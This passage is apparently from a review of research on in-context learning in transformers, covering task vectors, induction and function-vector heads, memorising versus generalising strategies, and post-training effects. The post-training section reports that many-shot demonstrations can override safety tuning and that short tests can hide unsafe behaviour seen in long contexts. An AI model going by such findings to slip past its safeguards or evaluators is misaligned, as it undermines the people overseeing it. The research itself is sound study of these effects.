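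A single vector may also be unable to represent some tasks. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such a vector acts like a single demonstration that combines the originals. Suppose the task is to copy a pair of numbers, and the demonstrations are (1, 0) → (1, 0) and (0, 1) → (0, 1). For the query (1, 0), linear attention over both demonstrations gives the right answer, (1, 0). If we add the demonstrations to make (1, 1) → (1, 1), the same calculation gives (1, 1), which is wrong. Dong and colleagues predicted that task vectors would fail on mappings that need several independent directions, and confirmed this in practical language models.

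### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights: seven Pythia models, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. To score induction, they gave each model random 50-token sequences repeated once, and measured how much of a head's attention went to the token that had followed the current token the first time. To score function vectors, they used Todd and colleagues' causal score, with ten demonstrations per prompt. They counted the top 2% of heads on the first score as induction heads and the top 2% on the second as function-vector heads.

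Induction heads and function-vector heads did not overlap at all in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. But the induction and function-vector scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score.

Yin and Steinhardt then disabled 1–20% of the heads by replacing each head's output with its average over the dataset, which removes the prompt-specific information from the output. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to score the heads. When they ignored the overlap between the two kinds of head, disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy the most, but disabling induction heads also lowered it more than disabling random heads.

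They repeated the test, this time disabling heads of one kind while sparing the top 2% of the other kind. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. Most of the accuracy lost from disabling induction heads in the first test had therefore come from disabling heads that did both jobs.

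The token-loss difference, by contrast, depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, although the gap shrank as models got larger.

Yin and Steinhardt think Olsson and colleagues reached a different conclusion mainly because they used a different measure. Earlier studies also did not separate induction heads from heads that do both jobs, and some used only small models. In the smallest model Yin and Steinhardt tested, with 70 million weights, the two kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy.

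The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. The function-vector score measures how much a head raises the probability of right answers on few-shot tasks, so we would expect few-shot accuracy to fall when high-scoring heads are removed. The induction score is based instead on where a head attends in random text. The more informative finding is that removing induction heads with low function-vector scores hardly affected larger models' few-shot accuracy. Even then, a head may seem unnecessary only because other heads can compensate for its removal.

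In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which then declined. Heads that became induction heads never had high function-vector scores. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that copying is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, so they may matter early in training even if the finished model can do without them.

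They also consider that the changing heads may perform both functions, with their induction scores falling as they take on other work. This fits less well with the finding that disabling function-vector heads with low induction scores causes damage. A better test would be to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, replicated both halves of the result in models they trained themselves. They compared an ordinary transformer with 3 billion weights, a model that started with four layers and grew to the same depth by copying layers, and a model that ran one block of layers twice. In all three, disabling function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than disabling induction heads did, while the reverse was true for the token-loss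 difference. But when the researchers disabled many heads, the grown and looped models depended more on induction heads for both measures than the ordinary one did. Ten of the grown model's twelve strongest induction heads originated as copies of two heads in the original four layers. All three models were trained on the same text in the same order, so training data alone doesn't determine which heads a model will rely on.

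### What the heads represent

The total effect of a group of attention heads can hide opposing effects within the group. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three Pythia models pairs of digits labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as A if the digits add up to more than 7. Some of the heads that responded to the labels supported the right answer, and others suppressed it. Disabling the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family.

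In one combination, disabling the supporting heads lowered the log odds of the right answer by 0.25, disabling the suppressing heads raised them by 0.29, and disabling both left them almost unchanged. Testing only the whole group would therefore have missed both effects. The roles also depended on the task, since a group that suppressed right answers on one rule task supported them on antonyms. However, the models were small and not very good at the tasks. In the combination above, accuracy before any heads were disabled was 54.6% on a choice between two labels.

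The format of a prompt also affects the function vector. Todd and colleagues had found that their vectors still worked when they changed prefixes and punctuation. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested larger changes in four models with 7 to 72 billion weights. They compared open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal (they pointed in unrelated directions) when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions.

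In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, an antonym vector from open-ended English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points on a prompt ending with "salty". The antonym vector from multiple-choice questions instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Opiełka and colleagues found other heads that represented a concept in much the same way in every format, but these had less influence on the answer. A stable representation of a task therefore isn't necessarily what drives the model's output.

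In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for task information in a small set of directions, or *subspace*, in Llama-3-8B's residual stream. The model saw 12 demonstrations of a relation such as country to capital. It answered 66% of queries correctly with intact demonstrations and 40% with corrupted ones. Copying 73 of the 4,096 dimensions from the intact run into the corrupted one raised accuracy to 60.5%, recovering 78.8% of the lost accuracy. Copying the other 4,023 dimensions had no effect.

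This shows that the information is concentrated, but not that it is about the task. The two runs had the same query, and the copied activations came from layer 30 of 32, where the model may already have worked out the answer. Hendel and colleagues avoided this problem by using an irrelevant query. Tang and colleagues also swapped the subspace between relations, which made the model follow the new relation 58.8% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size. But this test again used activations for the same entity, so it too could have transferred an answer. Tang and colleagues say they have not recovered the full circuit.

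None of these studies explains how a network builds its representation of a task. In *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, Raj and Reddy (2026) propose that the network builds it over several layers, and that what earlier layers extract determines what later ones extract. They tested this on regression tasks whose hidden weights follow a path down a binary tree. A tree with eight levels has 255 branching points, but only eight lie on any one path. Once one layer has identified the first turn, the next can skip half the tree. A one-layer network can't narrow the search this way because everything it extracts is fixed in advance.

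Small networks with several layers did better on this problem than one-layer networks that could extract the same total amount of information. Depth made no difference when the hidden weights came from a bell curve instead, in which case one finding gives no guidance on what to look for next. Raj and Reddy also took the settings that control what each layer extracts and replaced them with those from a run on another task. As their theory predicts, errors rose most when the two paths split near the top of the tree and the replacement began in an early layer. These were linear-attention networks trained only on regression. If language models work in a similar way, a function vector taken from one layer may be an intermediate state that lacks the details later layers extract.

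### From short word lists to long contexts

Most of this evidence comes from prompts with a few short example pairs and a one-word answer. Some of the results hold in models with about 70 billion weights. Yin and Steinhardt also found that function-vector heads became more important as models grew, but their largest model had 7 billion weights and no post-training. The trend may not hold in frontier models with contexts of up to a million tokens.

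The extraction method doesn't always transfer, even to other short tasks. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that effective function vectors tend to appear only at key tokens, such as the colon before an answer. When a task combined unrelated subtasks, a vector captured only a limited part of it. The researchers also could not use function vectors to make Gemma 3 models perform tasks without demonstrations. Gemma 3 may still have such vectors, but the method's success in one model family doesn't show that it will work in another.

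Context length can change which heads matter most. Kapl and colleagues disabled 9% of the heads in their models and measured the increase in loss at each position in a 4,096-token context. The increase largely levelled off at later positions when they disabled function-vector heads, but kept growing when they disabled induction heads. Induction heads eventually mattered more for predicting the next token in the grown and looped models, while function-vector heads remained more important throughout in the ordinary model. A ranking of heads measured at 500 tokens could therefore be wrong at 4,000.

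Long documents may also require a different mechanism. A vector that represents "antonym" is enough when the model learned antonyms in training, but the documents in *CL-bench* contain rules that models didn't learn in training. A model can attend back to a rule each time it applies it, so it doesn't have to compress the whole document into one vector. Hendel and colleagues likewise expected that complex tasks might need more than a single task vector.

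### What finding a circuit lets one predict

Induction heads are the easiest to predict because the rule they follow is known and applies to any tokens. We can predict that an induction head will favour "mol" after "zib mol kep zib", even though the words are invented. But the model's answer also depends on everything else that writes to the residual stream, including heads that suppress tokens that other heads promote.

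A function vector can show which task a model has selected in a particular run, and inserting the vector can change that selection. But it doesn't show which task the model will select for an untried prompt. In the dax and wug prompt, a researcher could identify every head that carries information about the labels and still have to run the model to learn whether it labels "coffee" as dax. The vector also doesn't explain how later layers carry out the task, so a researcher relying on it may miss errors that arise there.

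Experiments that disable heads support claims about prompts like those tested. If few-shot accuracy collapses without certain heads, they are necessary for most of those tasks in that model. Showing that a capability is absent is much harder, because another set of heads might produce it in a different context. Hendel and colleagues' 80–90% also leaves a remainder unexplained, which could include a rare but dangerous behaviour. Proofs and monitors based on a model's internals face the same difficulty.

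Asking a model which rule it has inferred is an unreliable way to find out. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) gave four instruction-tuned models, with 24 to 72 billion weights, 100 or 200 labelled examples that together fitted only one possible rule. A rule might require one attribute to be high and another to be low. The models predicted new labels with 67–83% accuracy, but applying the rules they stated gave only 50–63%, where guessing gives 50%.

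Checking each part of a stated rule separately showed that the models never named exactly the right set of attributes and usually listed nearly all of them. A model told the relevant attributes and their required levels could usually state the whole rule, but if the rule required a minimum number of conditions, the model often needed to be told that number too. Adding one wrong level for each attribute often made it fail again. Training helped much more. A 7-billion-weight model trained to state rules and predict labels got 97% of the rules and 98% of the labels right, and did about as well on two types of rule absent from its training. But a correct statement shows only that the model can work out the rule from the examples, and the model may still use a different procedure to predict the labels.

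## How training data and training time select a strategy

A transformer can learn different strategies for using its context, depending on its training data and how long it is trained. Researchers study this in small networks, where they can list every training task and calculate what an ideal version of each strategy would predict.

### Identifying an urn or estimating its contents

Suppose a network trains on draws from K urns of red and blue balls. Each training sequence comes from one urn, and each ball goes back before the next draw. The network has to predict the next colour. Let πₖ be the share of red balls in urn k.

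The *memorising predictor* works out which of the K urns the draws probably came from, and averages the known shares accordingly:

M(red | draws) = Σₖ p(k | draws) πₖ

Here p(k | draws) comes from Bayes' rule, with a prior that gives the K training urns equal probability and every other urn zero probability. The predictor memorises urns, not sequences, so it still learns from the context and works on sequences that never occurred in training.

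The *generalising predictor* has no list of urns. Its prior covers every possible urn, and it estimates the share of red balls from the draws. If all shares are equally likely beforehand, the formula is the one for a coin of unknown bias:

G(red | draws) = (red draws + 1) / (all draws + 2)

The table shows each predictor's probability that the next ball is red, given two training urns, one with 20% red balls and one with 80%.

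| Urn | Draws so far | Memorising | Generalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% red (familiar) | 8 red out of 10 | 80% | 75% |
| 80% red (familiar) | 80 red out of 100 | 80% | 79% |
| 60% red (unfamiliar) | 6 red out of 10 | 76% | 58% |
| 60% red (unfamiliar) | 60 red out of 100 | 80% | 60% |

On the familiar urn, the memorising predictor needs fewer draws to predict well, but the two predictors nearly agree after 100. On the unfamiliar urn, further draws make the memorising predictor worse, because the probability it assigns to the 80% urn approaches 1. The memorising and generalising predictors are precise versions of task recognition and task learning, respectively.

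### Data that favour learning from the context

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained transformers to label an image of a handwritten character (the query) after a context of eight labelled images. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could store the labels in its weights or, if the context contained a matching character, copy that character's label. In *bursty* sequences, the query's character appeared three times in the context.

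Two tests separated these strategies. One used new characters with randomly assigned labels, which the model could learn only from the context. The other used familiar characters with no match in the context, so the model had to rely on labels stored in its weights.

A larger share of bursty sequences improved learning from the context and weakened learning in the weights. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, as did using more varied drawings of each character. Giving each character several labels also favoured learning from the context. Ordinary text is similar, since rare words tend to cluster and many words have several meanings.

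Most of these networks were good at only one of the two strategies. The exceptions were networks trained on data in which a few characters were very common and most were rare, with frequencies following a power law similar to that of words in many languages. These networks memorised the common characters and also learned new ones from the context. Skewing the frequencies further reduced in-context learning.

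In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2026) predict from theory that making unusual tasks more common in pretraining helps a model select the right task when test conditions differ from training, but makes it generalise worse when training data is limited. They confirmed this trade-off on numerical tasks such as predicting random processes.

Chan and colleagues also found that recurrent networks of the same size did not learn in context from the character data. But recurrent networks can learn in context from other data. Those of Younger and colleagues learned new functions with frozen weights, and Xie and colleagues' LSTM beat their transformer, so in-context learning depends on whether the architecture suits the data.

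### A threshold in task diversity

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training tasks in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Their transformers learned linear regression with eight input variables from prompts of up to 16 noisy examples. Each task was a weight vector, and every training prompt used one vector from a fixed set.

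The transformers trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new weight vectors. Those trained on more tasks behaved more like ridge regression, the generalising predictor for this problem, and with enough tasks they matched it on new tasks. This is surprising because the memorising predictor has the lower training loss, so a network that minimised its training loss perfectly would never generalise.

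To find where the behaviour changed, Raventós and colleagues increased the amount of training data without adding tasks. With up to 16,384 tasks, more data eventually made the networks more like the memorising predictor, and therefore worse at new tasks. With 32,768 or more, it made them more like ridge regression.

The threshold depends on the set-up. It was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks for a smaller transformer. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, lowered it. Doubling the number of inputs roughly doubled the threshold, a modest increase given how quickly the range of possible tasks grows.

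### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues had stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of training for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded, while the training loss kept falling. Every context contained the query's character, so the network could have kept solving the training task by copying labels from the context.

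More character classes slowed the decline, while making the network deeper had no consistent effect. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline over the period tested. A developer could not have told from the training loss that the ability was disappearing.

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) shows the same contrast in a simpler system. With 10 training tasks, the loss on test data rose as training continued, whereas with 100 it fell steadily. The training loss fell in both cases.

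Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that a hybrid strategy replaces in-context learning in a two-layer network. Suppose training always paired character X with label 24 and character Y with label 25, and a test prompt swaps the labels, then presents X. A network that follows the context outputs 25. The final network output 24, but when that label was missing from the context, it did barely better than chance. On ordinary training sequences, the hybrid strategy and in-context learning both give the right answer.

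The second layer's weights hardly changed during the switch. Its attention heads copied labels under both strategies, but the information they received from the first layer changed. Anyone who inspected only the second layer's weights would have missed the switch.

In-context learning also appeared more easily when the hybrid strategy was available, because the two strategies share this second layer. In the 2025 experiments, in-context learning persisted when the query and its match in the context were exactly the same image, which makes matching easier. The same change kept it from fading in a 12-layer network.

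### A trade-off between loss and complexity

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) set out to explain both the diversity threshold and the fading with a single equation. They trained transformers on urns like those above but with more colours, on linear regression, and on a classification task in which the network labels a noisy copy of an item from its context. In each setting they varied the number of training tasks and the length of training.

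They placed each network on a scale from 0, for predictions identical to those of the generalising predictor, to 1, for the memorising predictor. If d is a measure of distance between predictions and h is the network, the position is

½ + [d(h, G) − d(h, M)] / [2 d(G, M)]

In all three settings, networks with few training tasks ended up near 1 and those with many stayed near 0. Networks with an intermediate number started near 0 and later moved towards 1, which is the fading seen in the character experiments.

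Wurgaft and colleagues model the network's prediction as a weighted average, p·M + (1 − p)·G. The weight p is the probability of the memorising strategy after N training steps, and its log odds are

log odds = γN^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 · (C_M^β − C_G^β)

ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training data than the generalising predictor's. C_M and C_G are the complexities of the two predictors, each defined as the length of the shortest program that implements the predictor. No procedure can compute this length exactly, so the researchers compressed the code and data for each predictor with standard software and used the smallest compressed size as an estimate. The other three numbers, α, β and γ, are fitted. α describes how quickly the benefit of further training diminishes, β describes the strength of the network's bias towards simple solutions, and γ describes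 the strength of the evidence.

Early in training the complexity term dominates. It favours the generalising predictor, which doesn't have to store a list of tasks. As N grows, the loss term catches up and the network starts to memorise. Extra tasks delay this for two reasons, because they lengthen the list and because they usually shrink the advantage of having it. (Bigelow and colleagues' equation for flipped labels and personas has a similar form, but its N counts demonstrations in the prompt.)

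Setting the log odds to zero gives the moment at which memorising takes over:

N\* = [log 2 · (C_M^β − C_G^β) / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose α is ½ and adding tasks doubles the complexity gap and halves the loss advantage. The fraction in brackets quadruples, so the changeover takes 16 times as long to arrive. The experiments confirmed that the time to the changeover grows faster than the number of tasks, although the last networks to switch did so later than predicted. Networks with wider feedforward layers memorised more, which the equation represents as a weaker preference for simplicity.

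Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three numbers using the outputs of networks from 11 training runs, without looking at the weights. The equation predicted the networks' outputs closely, including under training conditions left out of the fit. Across 72 combinations of architecture and data, it explained 97% of the variation in the regression outputs on average and matched 92% of the classifications. For the urns, the average rank correlation was 0.97.

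Of these studies, this one comes closest to characterising in-context behaviour as a function of training. But it required a list of the training tasks, formulas for both predictors, and outputs from comparable networks. Its accuracy figures cover only sequences from the training tasks. Predicting behaviour on new tasks is a harder test, because the two strategies can differ most there, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave it to later work.

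They disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens above the threshold. In their own urn experiments, even networks trained on many tasks drifted slowly towards memorising. On this view, the threshold partly reflects how long the experimenters trained the networks. Generalisation could still last indefinitely if there were so many tasks that the two predictors gave almost the same outputs.

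They also reject the label "non-Bayesian" for networks that generalise. The generalising predictor is optimal for the wider distribution that the training tasks came from, though not for the training tasks themselves. Learning it can be rational for a learner that starts out favouring simple solutions.

### Four strategies in a two-layer transformer

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) identified the circuits behind such strategies. They trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences from ten-state Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one, according to a table of transition probabilities. The training data came from K chains, whose tables they drew at random and then kept fixed.

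A network can memorise or generalise here, and in either case it can use the frequencies of single states or of neighbouring pairs. In the sequence A B A B A B A, single-state frequencies make A slightly more likely than B to come next. The pairs show that B has followed A every time. The combinations give four strategies:

| Strategy | How the circuit works |
|---|---|
| Generalise from single states | The first attention layer averages over the sequence, and a feedforward layer turns the frequencies into a prediction |
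| Generalise from pairs | An induction head finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them |
| Memorise using single states | The network uses the frequencies and the current state to retrieve a stored transition table |
| Memorise using pairs | The first layer encodes each neighbouring pair, the second attention layer averages the codes, and the last feedforward layer retrieves the table |

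The researchers found these circuits by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average value and measuring how much the predictions changed. The average that the pair-memorising circuit computes is a *task vector*, like those Hendel and colleagues extracted from language models. When Gibson and colleagues inserted the vector from one chain into a run on another, the network's predictions followed the table of the chain the vector came from.

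Nearly all networks began by generalising from single states. Those trained on few chains then memorised, at first using single states and gradually shifting to pairs. Those trained on more than about 94 chains instead switched abruptly to generalising from pairs. Many of these later drifted into memorising, which took longer with more chains.

The lower threshold, at about 94 chains, arises because two circuits compete during training. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, while the induction head forms in about the same time regardless. Whichever circuit predicts better early on receives more of the training signal, which slows the other's development. Gibson and colleagues tested this by slowing the learning of the induction head without changing the architecture, which roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation, by giving the last feedforward layer the identity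 of the current chain, raised the threshold tenfold.

Chance also mattered near this threshold. Among 64 runs with different random seeds and 94 chains, some developed the induction head early and others still had not after 50,000 steps. The architecture, the kind of data and the number of tasks were therefore not enough to predict the strategy.

The upper threshold, at about 7,000 chains, seems to reflect the network's capacity. Gibson and colleagues expect that above this threshold the network can no longer store and retrieve the tables, so it keeps generalising however long it trains. The figure is an extrapolation from how long networks took to start memorising. For K chains, that time grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², so going from 3,500 chains to 6,300 would multiply it by about 25. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains that networks memorised, gave a threshold of about 5,000.

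The two thresholds help reconcile the earlier results. A network between them generalises for a while and then memorises, as in the fading experiments. Near the upper threshold, this change could take longer than anyone trains a network.

A simplified version of the pair-memorising circuit could also generalise, given a large enough task vector and varied enough training data. So a task vector in a language model is not evidence that the model only recognises familiar tasks.

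### The same phases without a transformer

Explanations based on competing circuits suggest that the phases depend on the networks' ability to form circuits. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, November 2026) reported similar phases in kernel regression, which has no attention heads and learns no internal features. Kernel regression predicts an output by comparing a new input with the training inputs, using a fixed measure of similarity.

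The method was applied to the regression problem of Raventós and colleagues, with each whole prompt treated as one input. It predicted from the average training task when training data was scarce, and came close to the generalising predictor as the data increased. The theory predicts that it eventually memorises. Networks with fixed random features, which can process far more data, did memorise after roughly ten million training prompts.

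The explanation is that such methods learn simple parts of a function before complicated ones. Written as a polynomial in the numbers in the prompt, the memorising predictor has a low-degree part that approximates the generalising predictor. When the average training task is zero, the main term is proportional to

Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

where x is the query and the sum runs over the examples. This is also what one step of gradient descent from zero computes. The higher-degree parts depend on finer details of the training tasks, and learning them pulls predictions towards those particular tasks. Turnbull and Simon therefore describe generalisation as underfitting, a stage on the way to memorising.

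On this account, task diversity depends on how the training tasks are distributed as well as how many there are. In a problem with three inputs, Turnbull and Simon chose four training tasks that averaged to zero and varied equally in every direction. A random-feature network generalised almost perfectly from these tasks and had not memorised them after a billion training prompts.

The researchers also tested the idea on 12-layer transformers, each trained on 256 tasks. The sets of tasks had the same average and the same spread in every direction, but differed in kurtosis, which measures how common extreme values are compared with a bell curve. Transformers memorised later when the kurtosis was closer to a bell curve's, and kept generalising throughout training when it matched. So the number of tasks matters mainly because a larger random sample is more like the distribution it came from.

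These results show that the phases are not unique to transformers. Circuits may still matter, because a transformer needs some mechanism to carry out each strategy. The results cover only linear regression with Gaussian inputs, so it is unclear whether the polynomial account extends to Markov chains or text.

### Which strategy large language models use

An evaluator who tests a model on new prompts from familiar tasks may be unable to tell the two strategies apart. After 100 draws, the predictors differ by less than one percentage point on the 80% urn but by 20 points on the 60% urn. The evaluator therefore has to hold out whole tasks from training. The evaluator also has to repeat the tests after further training, because the strategy can change while performance on familiar tasks improves.

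Nobody can count the tasks in a large language model's training data, and Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to sort text into tasks or measure its diversity. The thresholds of 94 and 7,000 chains come from one small network and one kind of data, so they can't predict which strategy a large language model will use. Model size can't predict this either, because larger models can store more tasks but usually also train on more varied text.

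The character experiments suggest that a language model could rely on its weights for common tasks and on the context for rare ones. The 2023 study of fading suggested that the many rare words in text may explain why nobody had documented the effect in large language models, but it did not test such models.

Wurgaft and colleagues could measure which strategy their networks used because they could calculate both predictors. Nobody can do that for a large language model, because calculating the memorising predictor requires the full list of training tasks.

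## What post-training changes

Unlike the small networks above, which only learned to predict their training data, language models also go through post-training before release. Post-training can change a model's prior for a behaviour or its *rate of learning*, which is how far each demonstration moves it towards that behaviour. The difference matters to a developer who wants to suppress a behaviour, because a change that works in short contexts may fail in long ones.

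### A lower prior and a lower rate

If every demonstration of a behaviour is equally informative, the log-odds form of Bayes' rule reduces to

log odds = b + rN

where b is the log prior odds, r is the rate of learning and N is the number of demonstrations. Suppose that a *base model*, one with pretraining only, has b = −4 and r = 0.5. One kind of post-training lowers b to −6, and another lowers r to 0.1. The table gives the probability of the behaviour.

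| Demonstrations | Base model | Lower prior | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 18% | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 98% | 12% |
| 40 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 50% |

With five demonstrations, the two post-trained models behave identically, and both look much safer than the base model. With 20, the model with the lowered prior nearly always shows the behaviour and the one with the lowered rate rarely does, because lowering the prior moved the halfway point only from 8 demonstrations to 12, while lowering the rate moved it to 40. An evaluator who can read the models' probabilities could tell them apart by comparing each model's log odds at two context lengths.

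Post-training can also make a model *sharper*, pushing its probabilities closer to 0% or 100%. If it doubled all the base model's log odds, the probability would still reach 50% at 8 demonstrations, but it would fall from 18% to 5% after five demonstrations and rise from 73% to 88% after ten. Short tests would then make the sharper model look safer, even though it would be less safe in long contexts.

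*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated some of these effects in small transformers that predicted labels from simple rules. The data used in post-training changed the networks' implied prior over rules, while the training objective changed how sharp their predictions were. Post-training also weakened the networks' response to evidence for a more complex rule, but that response could still be decoded and largely recovered.

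### Comparing a base model with its post-trained version

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried to measure the prior and the rate in real models. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with its post-trained version, Instruct, on six datasets. Two tested common sense and logic, three contained yes-or-no questions about personas, like those Bigelow and colleagues used, and one contained requests that models are supposed to refuse. The researchers filled the context with demonstrations and recorded the probability of the matching response at each one. They then fitted a curve derived from Bayes' rule. For two competing tasks, it implies

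log odds = log(ρ⁺ / ρ⁻) + Kn log(P⁺ / P⁻)

Here ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the prior probabilities of the demonstrated task and its rival, and n is the number of demonstrations. P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities of a demonstration under the two tasks, and K is an efficiency factor that lets a demonstration count for more or less than one full update.

The Instruct model had lower priors for the unsafe behaviours, but with enough demonstrations both models assigned almost all probability to the demonstrated task. Arora and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning changes only the prior over tasks, not the model's knowledge of them. Other researchers have also found that long runs of examples can weaken trained safeguards.

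The fitted values are less clear-cut than this conclusion suggests. K was lower in the Instruct model on four of the six datasets, and on the three personality sets it was lower by a factor of 2.4 to 4.2. P⁺ also rose on those three sets, from 0.53–0.63 to at least 0.98. Post-training therefore changed more than just the fitted prior.

This doesn't show whether the rate changed, because the rate is K log(P⁺ / P⁻). Suppose the base model has K = 0.16, P⁺ = 0.62 and P⁻ = 0.40. Each demonstration adds 0.07 to the log odds. A post-trained model with K = 0.067, P⁺ = 1 and P⁻ = 0.35 gains the same amount per demonstration, although its K is less than half as large.

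Interpreting the parameters by their names also assumes that the Bayesian curve is the right one. Three curves with no basis in Bayes' rule fitted about as well on seven post-trained models with 1 to 405 billion weights, and Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the models are Bayesian. However, the Bayesian curve was better at predicting results for long contexts from short ones, at least in small transformers trained on Xie and colleagues' artificial dataset. When fitted to the first 5% of the demonstrations, it had an average error of 0.049 on the rest, compared with 0.062 for the next best curve.

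In the same small transformers, the effect of post-training depended on the method. Supervised training on one of the five hidden tasks abruptly shifted the prior towards that task once there was enough data, and larger models needed more data. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one response in a pair over the other, also changed what the models had learned about each task. It even lowered the probabilities they assigned to examples of the task it was meant to favour.

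*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that both supervised and reinforcement training on one family of numerical functions reduced prediction errors, however many examples the models were given. A better prior could reduce these errors without changing how quickly the models learn from examples, since expecting the right kind of function helps with every prediction. The supervised models also tended to do worse than the base model on much rougher functions, as we would expect if their prior had become too narrow.

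### Capability and steerability

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability elicitation, which resembles task recognition, from *in-context steerability*. Steerability is a model's ability to adapt to new information about a particular case, such as one person's opinions. The paper compares base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the steerability tests, the models predicted outputs such as a person's next survey answer from earlier ones.

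Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 steerability comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary capability tests, it lowered accuracy in 2 of 24 comparisons and raised it in 8. So a developer who tracks only standard benchmarks could miss the drop in steerability. The result agrees with the earlier finding that instruction tuning made PaLM models less willing to follow flipped labels.

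Part of the damage seems to be overconfidence. When Gemma predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, instruction tuning lowered its accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but raised its average loss from 1.50 to 4.10. This means the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to people's actual answers fell from about 22% to under 2%. We would see this pattern if the model had become more confident without becoming more accurate.

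Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may create very strong priors, or may train models too heavily on tasks with a single right answer. Their main figures average over different numbers of examples, so they don't show whether the model has a stronger prior or learns more slowly from the examples. Further training doesn't inevitably make models less steerable. When the researchers trained the base models on many sets of examples, each from a single source such as one person, loss was lower than the base models' in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons on new datasets. Accuracy mostly stayed the same.

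Clear demonstrations can overcome even strong priors. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes a counting task in which the right answer often conflicted with a model's general knowledge. Without demonstrations, the model assigned many right answers a probability near zero. With 16 demonstrations, its performance improved substantially.

Small gains from demonstrations are also weak evidence that a model ignores them. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), four demonstrations usually improved GPT-5.2's text classification by only 1–3%, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B often gained more than 10%. But on one sentiment task GPT-5.2 already scored above 95 out of 100 without demonstrations, so it had little room to improve.

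### Demonstrations in reasoning models

Reasoning models learn in post-training to write out intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens, before they answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek reported that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" its reasoning model's performance and advised users to describe the problem directly instead.

In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested whether better demonstrations would solve the problem. They showed Qwen3 models and smaller models trained on R1's output long, high-quality solutions to similar problems. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. The models often copied steps that didn't apply. For example, after a demonstration about forbidden pairs of neighbours, a model wrongly ruled out pairs in a problem that only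 forbade choosing three chairs in a row.

Yet demonstrations help R1 on other tasks. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment rose from 76.8% with no demonstrations to 91.3% with 30. A model can't work out by reasoning alone where the people who labelled the reviews drew the line between two levels, whereas a competition problem contains everything needed to solve it.

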